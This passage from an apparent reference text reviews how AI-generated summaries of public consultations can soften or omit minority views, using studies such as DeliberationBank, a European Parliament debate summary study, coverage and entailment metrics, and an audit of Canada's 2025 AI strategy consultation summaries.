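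On two questions the judge had not trained on, about phones in schools and flexible work, its rank correlation with people's judgments of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. This is a further problem for anyone who wants to use it for a real consultation. It is less of a concern for the minority tests, because they used the questions on tariffs and AI, which were both in the judge's training.

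It is also unclear how well the judge ranks models on representativeness. Its ranking of the five models that people had rated had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but a random ranking of five models would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

There is therefore good evidence that this judge gives minority opinions somewhat lower scores, but weaker evidence that the summaries cause the difference. The average scores also can't be used to estimate how often a minority view disappears completely, since a slightly lower average could come from a few total omissions or from many opinions being represented slightly less well.

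### Conflicting reports about input order

People sometimes also cite the same paper to claim that summaries depend on the order in which a model receives the opinions. This would be a serious problem for a consultation, because the date someone replied could affect whether the summary included their view.

The versions of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* differ on order bias. The October 2025 abstract lists it as a risk of using language models, and that version's introduction presents sensitivity to order as a finding, but its results section covers the number of opinions, topic, question type and model size, with no experiment on order. The revised version tests for an order effect in an appendix and finds none, though its list of contributions still mentions order bias. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page for the paper also carries the older abstract, so the claim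 is likely to keep circulating. The test is better evidence than the abstract, so DeliberationBank shouldn't count as support for an order effect.

### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Order did matter in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), a study of longer material. Five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. The debates date from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts.

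Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know whether a reader could tell from the summary who had argued what. Ordinary similarity scores are bad at measuring this. In a made-up debate about buying doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72 on one such measure, while a correct paraphrase scored only 0.62. The researchers instead had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original speech. With this method, the paraphrase scored 0.56 and the swapped version 0.50.

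They then fitted a curve to show how a speaker's score depended on when the speech came in the debate. The table gives scores calculated from their published coefficients for cases where a model summarized the whole debate in one step.

| Model | First speaker | Middle of the debate | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
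| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

GPT-5 was the least affected. With Claude Sonnet 4, a speaker in the middle scored less than half as much as the first speaker. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of the middle speakers.

Giving early speeches more space may be partly reasonable, because the European Parliament usually opens a debate with the member responsible for the report and gives the party groups' lead speakers early slots. The researchers did not shuffle the speeches, so they could not separate the effect of a speaker's importance from the effect of the speech's position. However, importance can't explain why the Claude models favored the beginning of the same debates while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the end.

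Length may explain why the results differ from DeliberationBank's. A debate in this study had about 25 speeches on average, and many of DeliberationBank's opinions were probably a few sentences long. The two studies also used different models and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order, and GPT-5's scores were lower overall with that instruction. Working in steps helped more. The models first summarized each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal. They then summarized the material from all the speeches under each heading before writing the final text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same kind of calculation puts the middle speaker at 0.26 instead of 0.17, and the first speaker at 0.38 instead of 0.46. So although extra layers of summarizing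 can lose a view, they can also protect it. In this case, the first layer guaranteed every speaker some text, which a one-step summary does not.

Two other gaps were harder to remove. The summaries represented left-of-center parties more fully than others, mainly because they included more of what those parties' members had said, not because they misrepresented the other parties. They were also less faithful to speakers of languages other than English, even when the models worked from the official English transcript. The researchers suspect that some of the meaning had already been lost in translation, since the Parliament's translators often worked through a third language. Their similarity measure is also less reliable for less common languages.

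### Disagreement among critics, and the missing human comparison

Film reviews are another test of how models handle conflicting opinions. Aghaebe and colleagues used films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes and estimated that in about 40% of cases, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. When the researchers let the model combine the reviews as it wrote, GPT-5 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could describe the disagreement reasonably well, but other models did much worse with the same instructions. The Qwen model is small by current standards, so size is not a reliable guide to how well a model does this task. A council could therefore lose minority views by switching models, even if it kept the same prompts and procedure.

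All the models in these tests now have successors. The results for GPT-5 suggest that stronger models may handle both disagreement and long inputs better, but even they can't fit every opinion into a short summary.

It is also unclear whether people would do better. DeliberationBank contains no summaries written by people, and Cunningham and colleagues compared AI summaries only with the original speeches. The film study used summaries by Rotten Tomatoes staff as its target, so if the staff had smoothed over a disagreement, a model that did the same would match them more closely. In an older study, Zhang and colleagues found that human-written summaries also scored badly for fairness, so a person might also have dropped what the model dropped. A fair test would give people and models the same comments, instructions and word limit, and ask the commenters to rate the summaries without knowing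 which ones a model wrote.

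## Measuring what a restatement leaves out

A reader can check an invented claim in a summary against the source. An omission is harder to find because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, it leaves no words in the summary to check. Researchers therefore have to start from the original comments and look for each one in the summary. Most do this with embeddings, but checking separate claims or using human readers captures the meaning more closely.

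### The coverage score

A coverage score shows how close one person's text lies to the nearest sentence of a summary. Mahajan defines it for person i as

c(i) = max_j cos(e_i, s_j)

Here e_i is the embedding of the person's text and s_j is the embedding of summary sentence j. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the objection to Mill Field has similarities of 0.31, 0.58 and 0.44 with the three sentences of a summary, its coverage score is 0.58, the highest of the three.

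A summary can score high even if it omits the person's point, such as when it drops the one paragraph about the weir from a long submission about traffic. A low score is also ambiguous. In Mahajan's example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", which would be only moderately similar to the original. Mahajan considers this a faithful generalization, though it is much softer. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

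The scale of similarity scores also depends on the embedding model. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92 with DeBERTa, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet. A score of 0.58 would be unusually low with DeBERTa and high with mpnet.

### The exclusion threshold

To say how many people a summary leaves out, Mahajan counts a person as excluded if their coverage score is below

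τ = c̄ − σ

where c̄ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. In practice this rule always marks some people as excluded, because it compares them with each other. Suppose five residents score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.06, and the threshold is about 0.54, so the rule excludes the last resident. A much better summary then raises everyone's score by 0.2. The threshold rises by 0.2 as well, and the rule still excludes the last resident, whose new score of 0.7 equals the best score under the old summary.

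When scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people fall below the threshold however good the summary is. Mahajan's overall exclusion rates for the two Canadian summaries were 16.9% and 15.3%, so they are very weak evidence of the summaries' quality. Differences between groups are more informative because the same threshold applies to everyone. If the rule excludes 40% of one group and 1% of another, the summary is closer to the second group's texts.

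A comparison of two summaries should use one fixed threshold for both. At a threshold of 0.54, the better summary in the example excludes nobody.

The rule is also unreliable for individuals. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, which gave the same result as the main one for 86% to 91% of people. Most of these matches are people whom neither model excludes. If two models each exclude 16% of people and give the same result for 86%, they both exclude only 9%, a little over half of each model's list.

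Another option is to count groups instead of people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) sorts lawmakers into factions and measures the share of factions that a statement covers, so a small faction counts as much as a large one. In its example, the factions have 5, 4, 2 and 2 members, and a statement that covers the two largest reaches 9 of 13 people (69%) but only half of the factions. However, a person whose reason is unique may not belong to any faction. According to the paper, longer statements could also score higher because they have room to address more factions.

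### Random quotations as a baseline

A coverage score needs something to compare it with. Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their texts as if they were a six-sentence summary, and calculated everyone's coverage again. The average over 2,000 such draws is the random-quotation baseline. The official summary on education averaged 0.514 against a baseline of 0.565, so it fell short by

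(0.565 − 0.514) / 0.565 = 9%

Mahajan acknowledges that six random comments would not make a usable report, but it is reasonable to expect a careful summary to cover people better than a random selection would.

The comparison favors the quotations, however, because they are whole comments written in the same style as the texts they are compared with, while the official summary consists of single sentences of policy prose. Some of the 9% could come from this difference in style and length. Rewriting each random quotation as a single official-sounding sentence before calculating its coverage could test this. Mahajan's methods include a related control, a restyled version of the official summary, but the main results report only the other baselines.

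In small consultations, quoted people also inflate the baseline because each one matches their own quote perfectly. With 50 participants and an average score of about 0.55, six perfect scores raise the average by about 0.05. With 2,496 participants, they raise it by about 0.001.

### Wasserstein distance

Coverage scores look at one person at a time. The Wasserstein distance instead compares the whole set of opinions with the whole summary. It treats the opinions as a pile of earth spread across the embedding space, and finds the least work needed to move the earth to where the summary's sentences lie. Mahajan uses the version called Wasserstein-2:

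W₂² = min Σ γ_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²

Here x_i is the position of opinion i, y_j is the position of sentence j, and γ_ij is the share of earth moved from opinion i to sentence j. With n opinions and J sentences, each opinion supplies 1/n of the earth and each sentence must receive 1/J.

Suppose nine residents hold one position and one resident holds another, and the two positions are a distance of 1 apart. The summary has two sentences.

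| What the two sentences report | Earth that has to move | W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's position twice | 10% | 0.32 |
| Each position once | 40% | 0.63 |

The summary that mentions the minority is twice as far from the opinions, because it gives half its space to a tenth of the people. More generally, if fewer than 1/(2J) of people hold the smaller position, a summary of J sentences is closer to the opinions when it leaves that position out than when it gives it one sentence. For a six-sentence summary, the threshold is 8.3%. An auditor who wants every position mentioned should not use this distance to choose between summaries.

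To make the calculation manageable, Mahajan reduced each embedding from 3,072 numbers to 50, which kept about 56% of the variation between texts. This creates a second problem for unusual viewpoints, because the reduction keeps the directions in which texts differ most, and a reason that only one person gives contributes very little to those directions.

The equal weighting of sentences is easier to fix. *SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether a model can describe its own range of answers. It splits a summary into separate statements and gives each one the probability that the summary implies. In a consultation summary, a view attributed to "a few residents" could carry a weight of 3% instead of counting as much as any other sentence.

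### Concept recall and precision

Another approach is to compare key phrases. Software extracts short phrases from the comments and from the summary, then looks for matches between the two lists:

recall = share of the comments' phrases that appear in the summary

precision = share of the summary's phrases that appear in the comments

A summary can have low recall just because it is short. Suppose the comments contain 2,000 different phrases and the summary contains 30. If each summary phrase matches at most 10 phrases from the comments, the summary can match at most 300, so its recall cannot exceed 15%, however fair it is and even if its precision is 100%.

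Mahajan found recall of 13% and 18% in the Canadian summaries, with precision of 77% and 83%, and called this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression. The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. In the education summary, about 23 of the summary's 30 phrases had matches in the comments, and these covered about 300 of the comments' 2,272 phrases, or about 13 each. If all 30 had matched at that rate, recall would still have been only 17%. A fairer standard would be the recall of a human-written summary of the same length.

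The method also matches word stems, so it misses paraphrases. If a resident writes about the "noise of the weir" and the summary mentions the "sound of the river", the method counts the phrase as lost.

### Negation, length and style

Coverage scores and Wasserstein distance both rely on embeddings, which have trouble with negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

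This also happens in larger tests. Blair and colleagues, whose reversed comment about religion and politics appeared earlier, built 875 similar cases from real comments. For each case, GPT-4o wrote one version with the same vocabulary but the opposite opinion, and another with the same opinion in different words. The embedding model all-mpnet-base, one of the two Mahajan used to check the Canadian results, placed the agreeing version closer to the original only 8% of the time. The best of the four models tested scored 48%, about chance.

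Telling the model which side to look for doesn't solve the problem. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, when a strong model was asked for arguments on one side of a claim, about 40% of its results took the other side. Further training reduced this to 2%, but in another test it more than doubled the share of results on the wrong topic.

Embeddings also have trouble detecting changed facts. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) paired each of 8,327 passages with two AI-written versions. One changed a single fact, such as replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. The other kept all the facts but used a different style and was usually much longer. A standard embedding model rated the version with the changed fact as more similar to the original in 99.6% of cases. Longer rewrites scored lower, but length can't explain the whole result, because even the shortest quarter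 of the rewrites scored clearly lower, on average, than the versions with a changed fact.

Liu and Shu isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 comments to between 10 and 150 words. The average similarity between comments rose from 0.90 at 10 words to 0.97 at 150 with DeBERTa and from 0.45 to 0.61 with BGE, but hardly changed with mpnet. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no link strong enough to matter between length and the individual numbers in another model's embeddings. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model.

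Changes in text length can produce false findings of homogenization. An earlier study by Liu found that conservative comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. But the comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, a test they call a length-only placebo, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The finding of a well-known experiment on short stories held up. Stories by writers who received an AI idea were still more alike when Liu and Shu measured them again with three embedding models.

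A similar placebo would be useful for coverage scores. If a group of dissenters scores low, an auditor can replace each dissenter's comment with a random comment of the same length and score the replacements against the same summary. If they score just as low, length may explain the dissenters' low scores.

A text's style and the order of its content also affect its embedding. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that writing style affects how widely embeddings spread out even when the topic stays the same. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) found that changes at the start of a text lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. If a resident leaves an unusual reason until the last paragraph, the embedding may barely reflect it.

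### Checking separate claims

Entailment is closer to what a reader means by "the summary includes my point". One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "A blind resident objects to the houses" entails "a resident objects to the houses", but the second does not entail the first.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, use a language model to split the sources into short claims and check which of them the output entails. The score is

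S = covered claims / (covered claims + missing claims)

The Mill Field objection contains at least four claims: the writer opposes the houses, is blind, navigates by the sound of the weir, and expects a terrace to block that sound. The table gives the scores for three of the restatements from the beginning of this reference.

| Restatement | Claims it entails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Softening: asks the council to consider the effect on the weir | Blind; finds the way by the weir | 0.5 |
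| Substitution: objects because of dangerous traffic | Opposes the houses; blind | 0.5 |
| Omission: residents object because of traffic, flooding and lost green space | None about this writer | 0 |

The softened and substituted versions have the same score but lose different things, so the list of missing claims is more useful than the score. The check also depends on how the model splits the text into claims. If it treats the whole objection as one claim about the houses, the weir will not appear on the list.

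The full method takes a lot of computation because it also compares the source claims with each other to find duplicates. With 3,000 comments of four claims each and a summary of ten claims, it would need about 144 million comparisons. Checking only whether the summary entails each source claim would need 120,000. Dejl and colleagues found that asking a language model to list what was missing worked surprisingly well compared with the more complex methods, though it was less robust and its results were harder to interpret.

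Whether an entailment check detects an omission depends on its direction. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) test whether each source text entails a summary sentence. The Mill Field objection entails "some residents oppose the houses", so this test would count the resident as covered even though the summary doesn't mention the weir. The test is a reasonable way to find out whose position a summary reflects, but it can't show whether the summary includes their reasons.

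Li and colleagues then compare groups, such as supporters and opponents. Their measure, Equal Coverage, is the average gap between each group's coverage and the overall coverage, so a lower score is fairer. If a summary covers supporters with a probability of 0.3 and an equally large group of opponents with a probability of 0.1, overall coverage is 0.2 and the measure is 0.1. None of the 13 language models they tested scored better than sentences drawn at random from the sources, on any of five datasets. However, the measure only reflects differences between groups, so a summary that covers no group at all would get a perfect score of 0. Random sentences may have benefited from this, since each one probably covers few texts from any group.

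*COVERAGE-TRACE* changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary, instead of searching the summary for the fact. If changing "weir" to "church bells" in the objection makes no difference, the summary probably left out the weir. The signal weakened considerably when the source was reworded without changing its meaning, so this method also depends partly on wording.

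### Stance before and after

Entailment can miss a change in strength, so researchers also measure stance before and after a restatement. The simplest method is to have people or an LLM judge place both versions on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). The average of the changes can hide a lot. If one writer moves from 80 to 60 and another from 20 to 40, the average change is zero, although both have moved 20 points toward the middle. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is

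(|60 − 80| + |40 − 20|) / 2 = 20

A summary of many people's comments has no single source text, so an auditor has to choose which comments to compare it with. Mahajan compared each summary sentence with the ten comments nearest to it in embedding space. Embeddings often ignore stance, so some of those ten comments could take the opposing position.

The judge also has to be reliable. Mahajan ran the same LLM judge five times and dropped the stance results for one of the two topics because the runs did not agree well enough. Agreement would not prove that the labels were right, since the judge could repeat the same mistake in every run.

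### Asking authors and blind readers

Authors know what they meant, so one test is to ask them whether they recognize their view in the summary. The ratings behind the DeliberationBank judge came instead from people who rated summaries of other people's opinions.

Recognition tests can overstate how well a summary preserves an author's view. Röttger and colleagues found that writers often approved AI paragraphs that gave readers a less accurate impression of the writers. Authors may also say they recognize their view because the summary covers the right topic. To help measure this effect, researchers can show some authors the real summary and others a decoy, which is a copy with the author's point removed. If 70% of authors recognize their view in the real summary and 50% in the decoy, only the 20-percentage-point difference is evidence that the point survived.

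In a recovery test, people who have not seen the original read the restatement and say what the writer wanted and why. The researcher then compares their answers with the author's. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) applies a strict version of this test to dialogue summaries, with instructions to check whether someone reading only the summary could recover both the subject of a claim and its role. A sentence that mentions the weir as a beauty spot would fail because it has the right subject in the wrong role.

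Readers can sometimes guess a common view without any help from the text. To correct for this, other readers can answer after seeing only the consultation question:

corrected rate = (observed rate − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

If 60% of readers correctly say that the writer opposes the houses, but 50% would have guessed it, the corrected rate is 20%. Almost nobody would guess the weir as a reason, so if 60% of readers identified it, that figure would hardly need correcting. The test is therefore especially well suited to unusual viewpoints.

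### A planted-view test

In a real consultation, nobody knows in advance which rare views a summary might omit. A researcher can get around this by planting a rare view and checking whether the summary includes it. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) used a similar method with AI-written conversations and news articles. They placed known pieces of information in sets of about 100 documents and asked models for summaries with a fixed number of bullet points. Each piece scored 100 points for full coverage, 50 for partial coverage and 0 for none. But each piece appeared in at least five documents, so the study did not test views that only one person holds.

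To test how a tool handles a rare view, a researcher could collect 50 sets of 100 real comments on a housing plan and check that none mentions the sound of the weir. The researcher would then make three versions of each set, replacing one, three or ten comments with ones that raise the weir objection, so that it appears in 1%, 3% or 10% of the comments. The planted comments should differ in wording, or the tool may group them as duplicates. They should also be as long as the comments they replace and appear at random places in the set.

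The model summarizes every set once at each level, with the same instructions and word limit. Blinded readers then judge whether the summary gives the reason, not just whether it says someone mentioned the river. An LLM judge could do most of this scoring more cheaply. In the study by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.72 with people's scores, compared with 0.77 between one person and another. Scoring with GPT-4o cost about a fiftieth as much.

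If the objection survives in 30 of the 50 summaries at the 3% level, its survival rate is 60%. A standard formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with p = 0.6, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 46% to 72%. The table adds invented results for the other two levels.

| Share of comments with the objection | Summaries that keep it | Survival rate | 95% interval |
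|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| 3% | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 10% | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |

These intervals apply only to this objection and this kind of comment. Fifty more runs with the weir would narrow them but wouldn't show what happens to other unusual reasons, so a serious test needs many different objections.

The results in the table would show that the model often drops rare reasons, but not why. To help separate the possible causes, the researcher could test a familiar argument by removing every comment about parking from the sets and then planting a parking objection at the same three levels. If the model keeps the parking objection 90% of the time at the 3% level and the weir objection only 60%, rarity within the set can't explain the difference. The model may favor arguments that were common in its training data, or it may give parking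 more weight as an issue that matters to more people.

To determine whether AI is responsible for the losses, people must also summarize the same sets without AI help, using the same instructions and word limit. The scorers should not know who wrote which summary. A set of 100 comments of 60 words each takes about 25 minutes to read, so the comparison is feasible. Several people should take part, because one careless or unusually careful writer could determine the result. Ideally they would do this work for a living, as planning officers do, since the practical choice is between them and the tool.

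If the human summaries also keep the weir about 60% of the time, the word limit or the instructions are a more likely cause of the omissions than the model. If they keep it in 40 of 50 cases, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 36 points. That would be evidence that the model omits the weir more often than people do, but with only 50 summaries from each, the size of the difference would be very uncertain.

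## Public consultations and group deliberation

Nobody plants test comments in a real consultation, so an auditor has to compare the published summary with the responses. This is possible for Canada's consultation on its AI strategy because the government released both the responses and its report on them. In April 2026, Mahajan, whose measures the previous section explained, used this material to audit two of the official summaries and concluded that they had largely excluded critics of AI, though parts of that conclusion are much better supported than others.

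### How Canada processed 64,600 responses

The consultation ran throughout October 2025. The ministry in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), received over 64,600 answers to 26 questions from more than 11,300 participants, 83% of whom answered as individuals and the rest for organizations. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) explains that a survey tool analyzed keywords and sentiment, and four language models (Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash) sorted the answers into themes and subthemes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages. The ministry then used the models' output to draft its report, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

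ISED wanted the system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. At that rate, it could still misfile about 6,500 of the 64,600. Because every error counts equally toward the target, a system could meet it and still miss most of the responses that express a rare view. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 responses oppose AI in schools. A tool finds 40 of them and wrongly gives the same label to 40 responses about something else. With 60 responses missed and 40 mislabelled, it has made 100 mistakes and is 99% accurate, but it has missed most of the responses that oppose AI in schools. To detect this, a ministry would have to publish the share of responses the tool found for each theme.

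ISED consulted outside researchers, who suggested using reports from the government's AI Strategy Task Force, a panel of appointed experts, to refine its search for "meaningful minority opinions". This could help the ministry recognize a technical point that only a few members of the public had raised, but it would probably help less with an objection that no expert shared.

### The audit and its revision

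Mahajan audited the summaries on education and skills and on safe AI and public trust. Each was six sentences long.

| April 2026 version | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| People in the audit | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage, compared with random quotations | 9.1% lower | 8.0% lower |
| People counted as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Worst-covered group | Critics of educational technology | People who distrust oversight |
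| Share of that group excluded | 78.6% | 88.1% |

The first result, that six random comments covered people better than the official summary did, attracts the most attention but is the least certain. In what appears to be a later version of the abstract, Mahajan reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The 9.1% and 8.0% shortfalls are therefore not settled.

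The overall exclusion rates don't show much, since the threshold will mark roughly 16% of people as excluded under almost any summary. The concentration of low scores in certain groups is more informative. The later abstract again reports low coverage among critics of educational technology and people who distrust technology and its oversight. In several better-covered groups, few or no responses fell below the threshold.

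The later version also tests whether a six-sentence summary could have done better. Mahajan selected passages from some of the submissions, no longer in total than the official summary, and measured how well they covered submissions not used in the selection. The passages improved both average coverage and coverage of the people the official summaries served worst, so lack of space can't fully explain the low scores. But the passages were chosen to score well on coverage, which gave them an advantage on this measure, and extracts may be less useful to an official than a report.

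The audit also excluded responses written mostly in French (71 on education and 83 on trust), so it can't show how well the summaries represented Canadians who wrote in French. It removed 91 responses on each topic because they had fewer than five words. This rule is reasonable for blank or unfinished forms, but it would also exclude a complete opinion such as "Ban it".

### Did the summaries filter out dissent?

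The education summary begins by saying that respondents "had a clear view" of what Canada needs, namely digital literacy for everyone and advanced AI skills for specialists. However, about 16% of respondents were in the group that opposed AI in society, the largest in Mahajan's analysis. Even if some members don't fit that label, which a language model chose, opposition was too common for "a clear view" to be a fair description. The summary mentions job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency", but presents them as reasons for better education about AI. Its six sentences don't include the view that AI should be kept out of schools.

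The LLM judge in Mahajan's stance test labeled four of the six sentences as softer than the nearest comments, one as matching them and one as reversing them. The sentence labeled a reversal put critical thinking ahead of narrow technical training, while the nearest commenters wanted critical thinking and the humanities to *replace* training in AI, so it looks more like another case of softening. Mahajan also checked how the summary handled three pairs of groups with very different views. The summary mentioned both sides in two pairs, but in the third it gave the case for workforce skills and left out the criticism of educational technology.

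The education summary softened dissent and omitted at least one form of it. There is less evidence for the broader claim that the summaries excluded people because they dissented. In the April audit, one skeptical group had an exclusion rate of only 0.7%, while a group that favored regulation had a rate of 50.2%. If opposition to AI determined who was left out, the skeptical group should have had the higher rate.

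The summary on public trust also ends by noting "strong skepticism toward generative AI" from many respondents. A passage outside the audited text describes opinion as divided between optimism about AI and skepticism about its risks. Readers of the whole report will therefore learn that many Canadians had doubts.

Readers may still get the wrong idea of what those doubts were. The sentence about skepticism goes on to mention demands for strict regulation and penalties. This represents people who distrust AI companies and want the government to control them, but not people who think the government will fail to do so, which may be why 88.1% of the group that distrusts oversight had low coverage scores.

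### Short and unusual responses

The April audit also looked for features of a response that predict a low coverage score. After adjusting for other measured features, the shortest fifth of responses scored 0.039 lower than longer responses on education, where the average score was 0.514, and 0.037 lower on trust. Responses far from the center of their group, which Mahajan calls semantically isolated, scored 0.010 lower on education and 0.006 lower on trust.

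That second effect, though tiny, is probably a poor measure of how unusual responses fared. The audit compared an isolated 40% of people with everyone else, but its list of features to adjust for included the isolation score that defined the two groups. Adjusting for that score removes most of the effect being measured. In a separate regression without this problem, isolation was the strongest predictor of coverage. An increase of one standard deviation in isolation was associated with a fall in coverage of 0.083 on education and 0.070 on trust.

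Part of this larger effect comes from the method, because Mahajan used embeddings to measure both isolation and coverage. A summary sentence about what a group has in common will tend to lie near the group's center, so a response far from the center will usually be far from the sentence too. The regression confirms that six general sentences resemble typical responses more than unusual ones, which would be true of most summaries, but it can't show whether a particular unusual reason was worth including.

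Some of the penalty for short responses may come from the measurement too, since length alone affects some models' similarity scores. People who wrote less may also have made fewer points for the summary to match.

The combination of the two features had no consistent effect. People whose responses were both short and isolated did worse on trust than expected from each feature's separate effect, but better than expected on education.

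Forceful language was associated with higher coverage, by 0.023 on education and 0.025 on trust. The audit measured forcefulness partly by counting words such as "must", "essential" and "critical", which are common in policy documents, so forceful responses may have scored well because they sounded like the summary. The paper's discussion section wrongly lists direct language among the things that lower a person's coverage.

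Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, the audit counted 154 as excluded both times. About 54 would be expected if exclusion on one topic were unrelated to exclusion on the other. Mahajan takes the difference as a sign that some people's way of writing makes them "structurally invisible" to AI summaries. Their opinions could explain it just as well, since someone who rejects AI altogether will probably say so on both topics. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could rewrite the same opinion in several styles and score each version against the same summary.

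### How much was the AI's doing?

The April audit can show that a published summary represents some people poorly, but it cannot show that a language model caused this. The audit had no human-written summary to compare with the official ones. People had also reviewed the models' output and drafted the report from it, and ISED has not marked which sentences came from a model. An official preparing a strategy to promote AI might have softened the criticism without a model's help.

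In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, points out that ISED did not disclose its prompts, its classification criteria or how its reviewers checked the output, and argues that the summary flattened real conflicts into "a false consensus". The legal scholar Teresa Scassa is more positive in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, crediting ISED with being transparent about its use of generative AI. ISED named its models and released the responses, so outsiders could audit the summaries, but they cannot rerun the process to see where a view was lost.

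The same models and reviewers also handled the Task Force's 32 reports. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the official summary of these reports with summaries he generated using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Some experts wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. Some also thought grants had become counterproductive because they protected companies from competition without helping them find customers. Geist found that the official summary largely left out these disputes and presented trust as a settled goal.

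The two AI summaries used to show what another AI-assisted summary lost could contain mistakes of their own. Geist asked for the major themes and the areas of disagreement, whereas ISED describes using its models to identify common themes. If the models could report the disputes when asked, the disputes may be missing from the official summary more because of ISED's instructions or later editing than because the models were unable to identify them.

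The official report also gave no figures for how many people held each view. In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to supply them by counting keywords in the entries. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts measure topics rather than positions, so a respondent who wrote that worries about privacy were exaggerated would have counted toward harms, because "privacy" was one of the keywords. Still, it is hard to guess from the official report, which lists many recommendations for expanding AI, that benefits and harms came up almost equally often.

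When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses, a spokesperson for the minister pointed to the published summary and data but did not comment on the weighting. The government appears not to have responded publicly to Mahajan's audit.

Other readers have already passed on shorter versions of the summary. Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026), a law firm's note on the report, opens with the government's list of key themes, which includes ethical research, risk-based regulation and AI literacy but not opposition to AI. A business reader who stops there will learn what kinds of AI policy Canadians wanted, but not that many had doubts about having more AI at all.

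### A vaping consultation and 90,000 fake responses

Publishing numbers would have helped readers of the Canadian report, but numbers can also mislead. In October 2023 the UK government consulted on plans to restrict vaping, including the sale of disposable vapes, and received 118,756 responses. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh later studied the consultation. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), a blog post by a Swansea councillor, quotes the *Mirror*'s account of their findings.

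The Department of Health and Social Care identified 76% of the responses, more than 90,000, as fraudulent. Nearly all of these were automated multiple-choice answers opposing restrictions on disposable vapes. Officials removed them, and 79.6% of the valid responses supported the plans.

Without the screening, the result would have looked very different. About 28,500 responses were valid, and 79.6% of those is about 22,700. If every fake response had opposed the plans, support would have appeared to be

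22,700 / 118,756 ≈ 19%

A measure that four in five real respondents supported would have appeared to have the support of only one in five. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its share of the responses would have reproduced this false majority, and might have reduced the real majority's view to a sentence.

The researchers thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign, but could not establish who organized it. They said it appeared to be the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal consultation on public health policy. The department replied that its controls had worked, which was true in this case, but the researchers warned that consultations with fewer resources may be at greater risk.

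Most of these bots ticked boxes, which leaves little text to summarize. Bots that write their own comments would be a harder problem, because a language model can give each comment different wording and a different reason. Fake comments could then look more varied than real ones. If a government responds with stricter screening, it may also remove real comments that look strange, and those are more likely to express unusual viewpoints. Screening therefore needs a check, such as having people read a random sample of the rejected comments.

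### How the Habermas Machine works

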